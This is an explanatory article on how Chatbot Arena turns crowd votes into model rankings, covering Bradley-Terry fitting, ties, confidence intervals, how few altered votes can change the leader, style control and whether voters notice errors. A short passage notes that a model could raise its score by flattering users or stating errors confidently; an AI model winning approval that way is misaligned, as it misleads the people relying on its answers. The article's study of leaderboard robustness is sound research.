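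The fit still gets each model's total right. A's two win rates add up to 125% in both the votes and the fit, and the totals for B and C also match. Finding errors of this kind requires the votes for each pair, because the published scores don't show them.

The compromise also depends on the schedule. If A and C had met ten times as often as the other two pairs, the fit would give 53.0%, 63.0% and 65.7%, staying close to the result for the pair with the most votes. Matching some pairs more often always makes their results more precise, but it changes the scores themselves only when the product rule fails. For this reason, the scoring method that Chiang and colleagues set out in 2024 gives less weight to votes on pairs that Arena shows more often.

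In an extreme case, results can form a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, where A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. If the three margins are equal and each pair has the same number of votes, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% chance of winning for each side in every match.

### Why every model needs a chain of battles

The product rule can compare two models that have never faced each other only if a chain of battles connects them. Without that chain, their scores are no more comparable than the ratings of chess players from two isolated pools.

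A single connection between two groups makes it possible to compare them, but not precisely. If two large groups each have a million votes inside them but are linked only by 100 votes between one evenly matched pair, the estimated gap between the groups has a standard error of about 35 points, and more votes within the groups cannot reduce it. After Arena retired the March version of GPT-4, that version could be compared with every later model only through chains of votes involving models that had faced both.

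The fit can still fail when battles connect all the competitors. If a new model wins all of its first ten battles, every increase in its score makes those wins more probable, so its best score is infinite. In 1957, L. R. Ford proved that for the scores to be finite, however one divides the competitors into two groups, someone in each group must have beaten someone in the other. Fang and colleagues describe a common remedy for data that fail this test, which is to add a small penalty for extreme scores so that the scores are always finite.

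### Near-copies

The leaderboard contains many near-copies, such as the two dated versions of GPT-4. The product rule is most likely to fail on these, for a reason economists have known since 1960.

The year before, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce had proposed, as an axiom of choice, that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. With only two options at a time, the axiom leads to the Bradley-Terry model. The economist Gérard Debreu objected with an example about recordings of music, which later writers retold with buses. A commuter is equally likely to drive or to take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. Under the axiom, the car, the red bus and the blue bus should each get a third of the trips. In reality, the two buses would share the half that the red bus had before.

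The objection matters for pairs too. Suppose a listener compares each of two recordings of the same symphony with a piano sonata, and picks the symphony half the time, depending on mood. Bradley-Terry must give both recordings the same score and predict an even split between them. But mood doesn't matter when the music is the same, so the listener may choose the recording with the better sound nearly every time. In Thurstone's terms, the two impressions are highly correlated, so the difference between them has little noise.

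In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. They labelled each pair by its family relationship before looking at the votes. Then they fitted a Bradley-Terry model that multiplies the log-odds by a different number for each kind of relationship, with 1 for unrelated models. Among decisive votes, the multiplier was 1.37 for two versions of one model, 1.26 for two sizes from the same generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%.

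Meta's Llama 3 had a large version with 70 billion parameters and a small one with 8 billion. Based on their results against the same other models, the large version should have beaten the small one 60.3% of the time, which corresponds to a 73-point lead. It actually won 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, which corresponds to a 105-point lead.

The evidence that the effect exists is good. It persisted when the researchers scored every model separately each week, used only English prompts, or removed each model's first four weeks. Newer data from 2025, with far fewer votes, gave multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. The size of the effect is less certain, because there were only 17 pairs of versions and the result depends on how ties are counted. Voters called a tie in 44% of battles between versions, compared with 35% between unrelated models. If each tie counts as half a win, as on Arena,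 the multipliers drop to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06.

The cause is harder to establish. Pairs whose answers used similar wording or formatting had more one-sided votes, which is consistent with Debreu's argument. But near-copies also tend to do well on the same prompts and may please the same voters, and Arena's data can't fully separate these explanations.

Arena shows only two answers at a time, so its votes cannot be used to test how adding a near-copy of a model affects a choice among more than two. Bakshi and colleagues tested this by having four AI models make 138,400 choices among two or three answers. A near-copy took votes mainly from its twin. Adding one raised the odds of the third model being chosen over the twin by about 10%, compared with adding an unrelated model of similar strength. When the researchers compared choices within each prompt, the shift fell to about 3% and could have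 been zero. Much of the effect may therefore come from twins being strong and weak on the same prompts.

Correcting the 2024 scores for family relationships barely changes the leaderboard. The average model moves 2.2 points and none moves more than 8, because about 89% of the votes are between unrelated models. The error matters more to a developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one, since the scores make that contest look closer than it is. In simulations, predictions from battles against other models stayed about 2.5 percentage points off no matter how many votes they used. About 400 direct votes between the two versions would give a prediction about as accurate, and more would reduce the error further.

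## How Arena turns votes into a published ranking

To produce a new leaderboard, Arena discards some votes, reweights the rest, fits the Bradley-Terry model and converts the results to an Elo-like scale. Choices at each step can move a model's score by a few points, which can change its rank by several places near the top of the leaderboard, where scores are close together.

### Choosing which models meet

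A vote is most useful when Arena knows little about how the two models compare. Chiang and colleagues therefore proposed a rule in 2024 that favours uncertain pairs. If a pair has n votes so far and its results have an estimated variance of v, the chance of drawing it is proportional to

√(v/n) − √(v/(n + 1))

Arena's sampling rule draws each pair of models in proportion to roughly how much one more vote would narrow that pair's margin of error. If two pairs have equally noisy votes but one has a quarter as many, the rule draws the pair with fewer votes about eight times as often.

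Chiang and colleagues tested the sampling rule in a simulation based on 213,576 real votes. Estimating the win rates of all pairs to a given precision took 6,800 votes with random sampling and 4,400 with the rule. Estimating the Bradley-Terry scores took 17,200 votes with random sampling and 16,400 with the rule. The saving was much smaller for the scores because the Bradley-Terry model already uses every vote to estimate every score.

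Arena's current policy is simpler. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), all public models typically have the same chance of appearing, but Arena can show new and leading models more often. At least one model in every battle must be public, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models. An undated version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, no longer mentions new or leading models and allows adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience". Arena told critics that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give users a better experience. Improving users' experience is a different aim from measuring uncertain pairs, although the two overlap when the leading models have similar ratings.

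Arena now starts some battles that users did not request. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), since March 2026 the site has turned 10% of its direct chats, in which a user talks to one model, into battles between two random models. Arena began counting these votes in May and found two new biases in them. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. For four of its leaderboards, including text, Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry fit to estimate its effect and remove it from the scores.

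### Discarding votes

In July 2025, Arena tightened two filters. The first limits how many votes are kept on the most frequent 0.5% of prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. The second uses a language model to find conversations in which the user tried to make a model reveal its identity, and removes a little under 4%. Later filters remove the rare battles in which a model was matched against itself, and remove image requests from the text leaderboard.

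Since September 2025, Arena has also removed votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns. Chiang and colleagues had tried a method for this in 2024. It compares each of a person's votes with earlier votes on the same pair, combines the evidence, and checks the total at five random moments during the person's first 100 votes, so that cheaters cannot plan around the checks. They tested it on 25 ordinary users and 25 anomalous ones, who had typed nonsense or repeatedly sent "hi". At the stricter of two settings, it caught 13 of the anomalous users, missed 12, and wrongly flagged one ordinary user. Such a method measures disagreement with the crowd, so it can also flag a sincere voter with unusual taste.

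### Weighting the votes that remain

Arena weights each vote by the inverse of how often its pair appears, so that frequently shown pairs don't dominate the scores where the product rule fails. Suppose model A has 9,000 votes against B and 1,000 against C. Each vote between A and C then counts nine times as much as a vote between A and B, so the two pairs carry equal total weight.

The weighting makes the results less precise. In this example, the estimate of A's average result against B and C from 10,000 votes is only as precise as one from 3,600 votes split evenly between them. When Arena introduced an improved version of the weighting in July 2025, it reported that margins of error grew and more models tied.

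Arena states that, because of the weighting, its scores "remain unbiased" however it chooses pairs. This is true in a narrow sense, since showing a pair more often no longer increases its share of the total weight. But weighting cannot supply votes on two models that were never paired, such as a retired model and one released a year later. It also doesn't change which models are compared or who voted when a pair appeared.

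### What to do with ties

The Bradley-Terry model doesn't allow for ties, so Arena counts each decisive vote as two wins for the chosen model and each tie as one win for each model, which makes a tie worth half a win to each.

Counting each tie as half a win narrows the gaps between ratings. Suppose A wins 39 battles, B wins 26, and 35 are ties. A has won 60% of the decisive votes, which would give it a 70-point lead if ties were ignored. Counting the ties reduces A's share to 56.5% and its lead to 45 points. Battles that start in direct chats have no ties, because Arena ignores those in which the user skips the vote, so the same difference in quality will tend to produce a larger gap there.

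Statisticians have long had models that treat a tie as a separate outcome. In one from 1967 by P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper, the judge declares a tie whenever the difference between two impressions is too small to notice. Roger Davidson's model of 1970 instead adds a third term to the Bradley-Terry formula. If A and B have strengths a and b, then

P(tie) = ν√(ab) / (a + b + ν√(ab))

where ν (the Greek letter nu) sets how common ties are. The odds of A winning a decisive vote are still a to b, so Davidson's scores describe decisive votes, while Arena's describe the share of points including ties.

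Both of these models use a single number for the tendency to tie. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) let this number vary from pair to pair, using a few shared factors instead of a separate number for each of thousands of pairs. This fits the pattern of ties better, but the top of the ranking hardly changed. That is not very surprising, because Davidson's model, like Arena's method, rates each competitor by its wins plus half its ties.

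A more basic objection is that a tie may not mean two models are equally good, since both may answer a very easy question correctly even if their general abilities differ. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined three sets of Arena votes in which 30–40% of battles were ties. In a sample of 3,000 battles, ties were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the models' ratings had little effect on how likely a tie was.

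The last of these findings is weaker evidence than it seems, because Davidson's formula, in which ties do depend on how close the two models' ratings are, predicts only a small effect. If equal models tie 35% of the time, the formula predicts that models 200 points apart will tie 31.5% of the time.

Tang and colleagues also ran four rating systems with and without the ties. Ignoring ties when updating the ratings improved predictions of later battles, including those that ended in ties, by an average of 0.5% to 3%, depending on the system. These gains are relative, so in one case a rise in accuracy from 46.3% to 47.3% counted as about 2%. Removing the same number of battles at random did not improve predictions. All four systems updated their ratings one battle at a time, and Elo gained the most. Arena fits its ratings to all votes at once, so it might benefit less.

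### From scores to the published scale

The fit produces scores on a logarithmic scale. Arena multiplies each score by 400 and adds 1,000. Since only differences between scores have meaning, Arena then shifts the whole list so that one reference model has a fixed rating. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), the reference model is Mixtral 8x7B, an open model by the French company Mistral, and its rating is always 1,114.

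A 10-point lead corresponds to an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−10/400)), or 51.4%. If 35 in 100 battles are ties, the leading model wins about 34 and loses about 31, a difference few users would notice in their own chats.

A 10-point lead also takes many votes to detect. If two models meet directly and every vote is decisive, the 95% margin of error on their rating difference falls to 10 points after about 4,600 votes. Arena would need about 9,500 to have an 80% chance of detecting the lead. But most evidence about a pair comes from their votes against other models, which is less efficient. If the two never met but each faced evenly matched opponents of known strength, each would need about 9,300 decisive votes to reach the same margin of error. Arena lists a model after as few as 1,000 votes, when its rating is still uncertain by about 20 points in either direction.

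### Intervals and shared ranks

Arena publishes a 95% confidence interval with each score. Until July 2025, it calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, which means refitting the scores many times, each time to a new set of votes drawn at random, with repeats, from the real ones. It now uses a formula that gives nearly the same intervals with far less computation. The formula that Chiang and colleagues chose in 2024 is valid even if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. In that case, however, the interval is for the best-fitting score, and the product rule can give wrong predictions for particular pairs of chatbots.

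Chiang and colleagues rank each model at one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Counting every model that could be better instead gives the worst rank the model might have. *MathDuels* (2026), a benchmark in which AI models set and solve mathematics problems, applies this method to 19 models and finds that the average model could occupy about five ranks.

Arena published an example with its ranking code, using votes released in July 2025. The ten highest scores in that example show how this works. The last column counts only these ten models.

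| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Rank | Worst possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1124.07 | 1117.61–1130.53 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March preview | 1097.88 | 1082.00–1113.77 | 2 | 6 |
| Grok 4 | 1093.34 | 1078.44–1108.25 | 2 | 8 |
| o3 | 1079.39 | 1072.86–1085.92 | 2 | 9 |
| ChatGPT-4o, March version | 1078.14 | 1071.33–1084.94 | 2 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, May preview | 1074.80 | 1064.55–1085.05 | 2 | 10 |
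| DeepSeek R1, May version | 1074.48 | 1067.19–1081.78 | 3 | 10 |
| Grok 3 preview | 1071.28 | 1063.70–1078.85 | 3 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, experimental | 1067.21 | 1059.38–1075.04 | 4 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1061.26 | 1055.31–1067.22 | 6 | 10 |

Only first place is clear. Five models share second place, although their ratings differ by up to 23 points. Gemini's May preview and DeepSeek R1 are rated a third of a point apart, yet the preview ranks second and DeepSeek third, because the preview's wider interval just reaches that of the March preview, while DeepSeek's falls 0.22 points short. This rule can give a model a better rank simply because less is known about it. Publishing the worst possible rank as well shows the uncertainty.

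In a November 2025 post on its ranking method, Arena wrote that it had always reported intervals and shown the ties they imply. By June 2026, the leaderboard also had a "rank spread", a range of possible ranks for each model.

Checking whether two intervals overlap is a stricter test than necessary for a single pair of models. If two ratings are independent and equally precise, their 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the gap is about 1.4 times as large as a direct test of the difference would require. But a leaderboard makes thousands of comparisons at once, and some will be wrong by chance. If a hundred models each have a 95% interval, about five of the intervals can be expected to miss the true rating. Chiang and colleagues pointed out that guaranteeing all the ranks together requires wider intervals.

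*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) calculated ranges with such a guarantee from about 140,000 Arena votes. The ranges matched Arena's rank spread for about half the models and were wider for the rest. The newer *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) tests the differences between scores directly while adjusting for the number of comparisons. For example, its method certifies a model as one of the top five only if the model's worst possible rank is fifth or better.

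### Public code and early scores

Arena released its ranking code, Arena-Rank, in December 2025. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* explains that nobody had maintained the earlier public code since the project became a company. The new package includes the weighting and the formula for the intervals, runs more than 30 times as fast, and can rank basketball teams or video-game players too. Anyone can use it to recalculate a leaderboard from the released votes, but these are only a fraction of the total, so outsiders can check the method more thoroughly than the published scores.

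Arena also publishes some scores before it has the usual evidence. When a company releases a model it has tested under a code name, Arena marks the score "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the public version. On 30 July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which produces a score in under an hour without waiting for human votes on the new model.

AutoEval estimates a new model's rating using a reward model that Arena trained on millions of past votes. The new model answers prompts from recent battles. For each prompt, the reward model scores the new answer and an answer from the original battle, and converts the difference into a probability that a person would prefer the new answer. Arena enters these probabilities as votes, combines them with human votes on the other models, and calculates the ratings as usual. The leaderboard labels the result "AutoEval" and updates it as human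 votes arrive.

To test the system, Arena trained a reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score models released later. The resulting ranking correlated with the human one at more than 0.98. A high correlation is easier to reach when the models differ widely, so the results for individual pairs are more informative. Among more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better of two over 90% of the time when they were more than 10 points apart, and every time when they were more than 15 apart. The human votes couldn't separate models within 5 points of each other either.

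This is accurate enough for choosing which models to test further, but not for settling a close contest for first place. The test covered three months at most. Arena calls human preferences a moving target, and a reward model trained on old votes cannot predict how they will change.

### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes they could delete to change which model ranked first. Trying every combination would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes and refitted the scores to check the result.

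In a public set of 57,477 Arena votes, deleting two votes was enough to move GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. Deleting three changed which models were in the top five. In most of the other datasets, deleting well under 1% of the votes or games also changed the leader.

| Dataset | Votes or games | Deletions needed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
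| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.094% |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench may be so much more robust because it has 80 carefully written questions and expert judges. But it also compares only six models, so the top model was less likely to have a close rival.

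The two deleted votes were both losses for GPT-4-1106-preview, against models ranked 43rd and 45th. An upset lowers a model's score no more than any other loss does, but only if the schedule of battles is fixed, and deleting a battle changes the schedule. The model keeps all its wins, and its score no longer reflects a battle it should almost certainly have won. The score therefore rises by nearly twice as much as it would if a loss to an equally rated model were deleted.

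Even so, one vote has a tiny effect. For a model with 5,000 battles, mostly against close rivals, deleting such a loss adds roughly 0.13 points. Two deletions can therefore overturn a lead of only about a quarter of a point, or an expected score of 50.04%. The two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied, and any reasonable confidence interval would have shown it.

Intervals do not fully solve the problem. Huang and colleagues found datasets in which the intervals put one model alone in first place, but a few deletions were enough to make it share the position. Some models will always be close to the boundary between overlapping and separate intervals, as DeepSeek R1 was.

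### Deleting, adding and reversing votes

In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) extended the method to adding votes and reversing their outcomes. In their analysis of the same 57,477 votes, changing the top model took five deletions, three reversals or nine additions. Reversals are the most efficient because each one takes a win from one model and gives it to the other.

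They also set a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked model had to overtake its rival by enough that their intervals no longer overlapped. Across seven datasets, this took about 13 times as many changes on average. At the boundary between 22nd and 23rd place in the Arena data, the deletions needed rose from 2 to 19 and the reversals from 1 to 12, which is still at most 0.03% of the votes.

The ranking as a whole was much more stable. Oyarhoseini and colleagues measured agreement between the old and new order with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair in the same order. After 30 reversals chosen to disrupt the ranking as much as possible, τ was still about 0.985, meaning that only about 15 of the 2,016 pairs among the 64 models had changed order. Random changes had almost no effect.

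Removing a model changed the ranking more. When the researchers deleted the most influential model and all its battles, which made up 6.2% of the total, 28 of the remaining models changed rank and one moved ten places. Models with many connections to others had the largest effect. A ranking can therefore depend heavily on whether it still counts a removed model's battles. Arena regularly retires models, but it said in August 2025 that it still uses their old battles to calculate the other models' scores.

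### What the interval leaves out

A model's score can have a narrow confidence interval even if deleting two votes would move the model out of first place. The interval describes how much the score would vary if Arena collected another batch of votes from the same kind of people, on the same kind of prompts. In a new batch, some upsets would disappear and others would take their place, and most of these changes would cancel out. When the researcher deletes the two most influential votes, the effects add up because the votes were chosen for that purpose.

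More votes reduce random error, but not the bias from a constant share of bad votes. Suppose two models are equally good, but 1% of voters always choose A while the rest split evenly. A's expected score is then 50.5%, a lead of 3.5 points. After a million direct votes, the margin of error on that lead is 0.7 points, so the interval lies well above the true difference of zero.

The formula also treats each vote as separate evidence. If ten people cast a hundred votes each and always follow their own habits, their thousand votes reveal less about the public than one vote each from a thousand people. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that the Arena votes it analyses don't identify the voters. Without that information, an outside researcher may be unable to correct for repeat voters.

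The mix of voters can change the ranking even when everyone votes honestly. For example, programmers might prefer model A to model B 55% of the time, while everyone else prefers B to A 55% of the time. A would then lead by 7 points if programmers cast 60% of the votes, but B would lead by 14 if they cast only 30%. With enough votes, Arena could measure either lead to within a point, but the confidence interval would not show that a different mix of voters could reverse the order.

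## What voters reward in an answer

A voter on Arena can vote without reading either answer to the end. Researchers can find out how much this matters by asking someone to judge the same answers more carefully and counting how often the two verdicts match.

### Crowd votes and expert votes

Chiang and colleagues made this comparison in 2024, using a random sample of 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo, one of the strongest models of the time, and either Llama 2 13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The experts were Berkeley graduate students who didn't know which model had written which answer. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

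| | Against Llama 2 13B | Against GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, crowd and expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Agreement, crowd and expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| Agreement, expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo's win rate, crowd | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo's win rate, expert 1 | 89.4% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo's win rate, expert 2 | 86.9% | 89.4% |

The experts disagreed with each other in 10% to 20% of battles, mostly on prompts with no single correct answer. The crowd disagreed with the experts somewhat more often. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the difference to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors, and judged the overall quality of the votes to be decent.

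The agreement rates are less impressive than they look because the battles were one-sided. If the win rates leave out ties, someone who always picked GPT-4 Turbo would have agreed with the experts in 82.5% to 89.4% of battles, more often than the real voters did in either pairing. The sample also can't show how well voters distinguish between models of nearly equal strength, and those close comparisons decide the top of the leaderboard.

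The win rates are more reassuring, because the crowd and the experts both put GPT-4 Turbo well ahead of Llama 2 13B. The crowd's votes imply a lead of about 250 points, and the experts' verdicts imply 330 to 370. Careless voting would produce the crowd's smaller gap, since random mistakes pull every win rate towards 50% without favouring any model. A shared bias, such as a preference for longer answers, is more dangerous to a ranking because it can change the order.

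### How style control works

In August 2024 many people were puzzled that GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high on Arena and that Anthropic's Claude models ranked so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, a statistical adjustment, to find out how much of these rankings came from presentation.

The adjustment starts by measuring four things in each answer: its length in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and the number of headings, lists and pieces of bold text. For each of the four, it then calculates the relative difference between the two answers:

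(amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. A gap of 20 tokens gives a difference of 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. LMSYS then rescaled the differences so that their effects could be compared.

The four differences go into the Bradley-Terry regression as extra variables, so the log-odds of A beating B become

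A's score − B's score + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

where each z is one of the rescaled differences and each γ (the Greek letter gamma) is a coefficient for how strongly that difference sways votes. The regression estimates the model scores and the four coefficients together. The published score then describes how a model would do if both answers had the same length and formatting, so that every z was zero.

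This works mainly because the length of a model's answers varies. The same model writes more than its opponent in some battles and less in others, and the regression compares its results in the two cases. If each model always wrote answers of one fixed length, the regression could hardly separate the effect of length from the effect of the model's other qualities.

LMSYS estimated the coefficients three times, with different features in the regression.

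| Features included | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length matters far more than formatting. If the rescaled difference is measured in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer that is one standard deviation longer has 1.28 times the odds of winning. Between two otherwise equal models, that raises the chance of winning from 50% to 56%, equivalent to a 43-point lead. The same increase in lists, headings or bold text adds only three to five points. The formatting coefficients are larger when the regression omits length, because longer answers also tend to contain more formatting.

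Suppose model A wins 58% of its decisive votes against model B, a lead of 56 points, and its answers are typically one unit longer. Subtracting the 43 points for length leaves a lead of 13 points, or an expected win rate of about 52%.

### Which models moved

Style control left ChatGPT-4o in first place but rearranged much of the list below it. The table shows some ranks before and after each version of the adjustment.

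| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, latest version | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grok 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok 2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The adjustment moved Grok 2 mini from ten places above Claude 3 Opus to eight places below it. On the prompts that Arena classes as hard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, and GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh.

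The result depends on which features the regression controls for. Claude 3 Opus rose to eighth when it controlled for formatting alone, but only to tenth when it also controlled for length. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as style before the regression can remove its effect.

Arena said in an April 2026 post that it publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. Outsiders can repeat the adjustment because LMArena's public ranking code includes it and the votes released in July 2025 come with length and formatting counts. In that release, which covers April to July, Arena (2025) found that the style coefficients had stayed fairly stable.

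Voters outside Arena also tend to prefer longer answers. Scale AI, which supplies training data, runs a competing leaderboard among registered users of its chat application. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) reports that answers 2,000 tokens shorter than their rivals won 20% of the time, while those 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tends to write at length, fell from first to fourth when Scale AI adjusted for length. OpenAI's o3, which often returned unformatted text, rose from ninth to fifth when Scale AI adjusted for formatting alone.

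### Tone and emoji

In 2025, Arena tested whether cheerfulness wins votes too. It counted the emoji in each answer and had a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, label the tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. When Arena added these features to the style-control regression, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, both known for their emotional style, dropped in the ranking, and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

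Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, which corresponds to a 100-point lead, and beat negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena attributes this to some users asking a model to insult them for fun and voting for the one that does it properly. Neutral answers lose to every tone except mildly negative.

These raw win rates partly reflect which models write cheerfully. The regression is better evidence because it also estimates the strength of the models, and a positive tone still had a strong effect, even without the formatting features. Arena planned to offer the adjustment in every category, but the leaderboard history it released in April 2026 has no separate version for tone.

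### What the regression can't separate

Style control estimates one average effect for lists and removes it from every answer that uses one. A numbered list helps someone assembling a bookshelf but only makes a reply to a yes-or-no question look thorough, so the adjustment takes away some credit that the bookshelf answer deserved.

LMSYS acknowledged this problem for length. A model that works through a reasoning question step by step writes more and also gets more answers right, so the regression may count some of the benefit of being right as an effect of length. LMSYS hoped to run randomized trials in which researchers would deliberately vary the length or formatting of answers.

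Scale AI's users, for example, favoured answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they interpreted the delay as a sign of deeper thought. Adjusting for loading time alone moved the "thinking" version of Claude Opus 4.1, which reasons at length before it answers, from second place to seventh. But the thinking versions of Claude did beat the ordinary ones on difficult prompts, so the adjustment probably also removed some credit for better answers.

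The opposite problem arises with traits that nobody has measured. If a model wins votes by flattering its users, and the regression has no variable for flattery, those votes raise the model's score. So do votes it wins by stating errors confidently. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) hypothesized that people are more likely to believe a claim if it is worded assertively, and that complex language makes the writer seem more knowledgeable.

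Measuring such traits is difficult. In a personal blog, Liu (2026) tried to predict the winners of about 98,000 public Arena battles from eleven surface features, including a score for flattery. The flattery score had no significant effect, but a simple text measure can easily miss praise that a reader would notice. Using all eleven features, the predictor could tell a random win from a random loss 65.6% of the time (guessing would give 50%). For models of nearly equal strength, the figure was 58.5%. Liu concluded that formatting decides these close contests, but a result only slightly better than chance does not support so strong a claim.

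### Whether voters notice errors

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) used answers with planted errors. Wu and Aji had GPT-4 answer 40 general-knowledge questions in twelve versions that differed in length, factual accuracy and quality of English, and edited the answers where necessary. On the job site Amazon Mechanical Turk, 377 workers made 5,280 comparisons and had to wait 20 seconds before submitting each one. Twenty experts, all with a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200. Wu and Aji then gave each version an Elo rating.

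| Version of the answer | Crowd | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Correct with grammatical mistakes, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
| About three major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |

The major errors were obvious, such as a recommendation to drink ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. Yet at equal length, the correct version had an expected score of only 59% against the one with major errors based on the crowd's ratings, compared with 83% based on the experts'. The crowd rated the long answer with major errors 55 points above the short correct one, while the experts rated it 137 points below.

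Experts also preferred length, rating the long correct answer 133 points above the short one. The longer answer presumably contained more useful advice, so this preference is not necessarily a mistake.

The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence about Arena. Each version appeared in only about 33 of the experts' comparisons, so the expert ratings are rough. The crowd workers were also paid to judge answers to questions they hadn't asked, whereas visitors to Arena choose their own questions and may care more about the answers. Still, it is discouraging that Wu and Aji's attempted remedy, asking the crowd to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, brought no significant improvement.

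Votes on models that search the web give more direct evidence, because researchers can check an answer's citations. *Search Arena* (2025) examined whether each cited source supported the claim attached to it. Supporting citations raised an answer's chances of winning, with a coefficient of 0.29. Irrelevant citations helped almost as much, at 0.27, so voters evidently liked to see sources but rarely opened them. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

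People sometimes judge answers more attentively outside Arena. *SciArena* (2025) found that voters on its platform for questions about scientific literature clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations. Length also mattered less there, with a coefficient of 0.141 compared with 0.25 on Arena. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that human judges penalized answers whose in-text citations didn't match the reference list, although length still had a large effect. That kind of mismatch is easier to spot than a source that doesn't support a claim, because readers don't have to open and read the source.

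### Surge AI's review of 500 votes

Surge AI, a company that sells data labelled by experts, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one of the two examples it published, a user asked about a line from *The Wizard of Oz*. The winning answer placed it at Dorothy's first sight of the Emerald City, and the losing answer correctly placed it at her arrival in Oz. In the other, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so a recipe for the larger pan would overflow the smaller.

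Surge AI's disagreement with 52% of the votes doesn't show that those votes were wrong. The review doesn't explain how the company chose the votes, how many people judged them or how it counted ties. Two judges who picked answers by coin toss would disagree half the time. If Arena's votes were no better than that, all models would have roughly the same rating, and the experts of 2024 would not have agreed with the crowd in 73% to 83% of battles. The high rate of disagreement is much easier to explain if many of the 500 battles were close, or if Surge AI counted a tie against a decisive vote as a disagreement. Surge AI also gives no timing data for its claim that voters skim for two seconds.

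Surge AI has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Public benchmarks help firms like it sell data and evaluations, according to Sacra's investor research piece *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model*. But anyone can check the cake pan error by measuring the pans, and Chiang and colleagues had noticed the same kind of error in their own sample.

### The case for letting users judge

Arena argues in its defence that people know best what they need, and writes in its *FAQ* that good evaluations should reflect "real-world diversity and lived experience, not just expert opinion". An expert can check the dates in a retirement speech, but only the person giving it knows whether it sounds right. Even where facts matter, a beginner may learn more from a long explanation with a small error than from a flawless sentence written for specialists.

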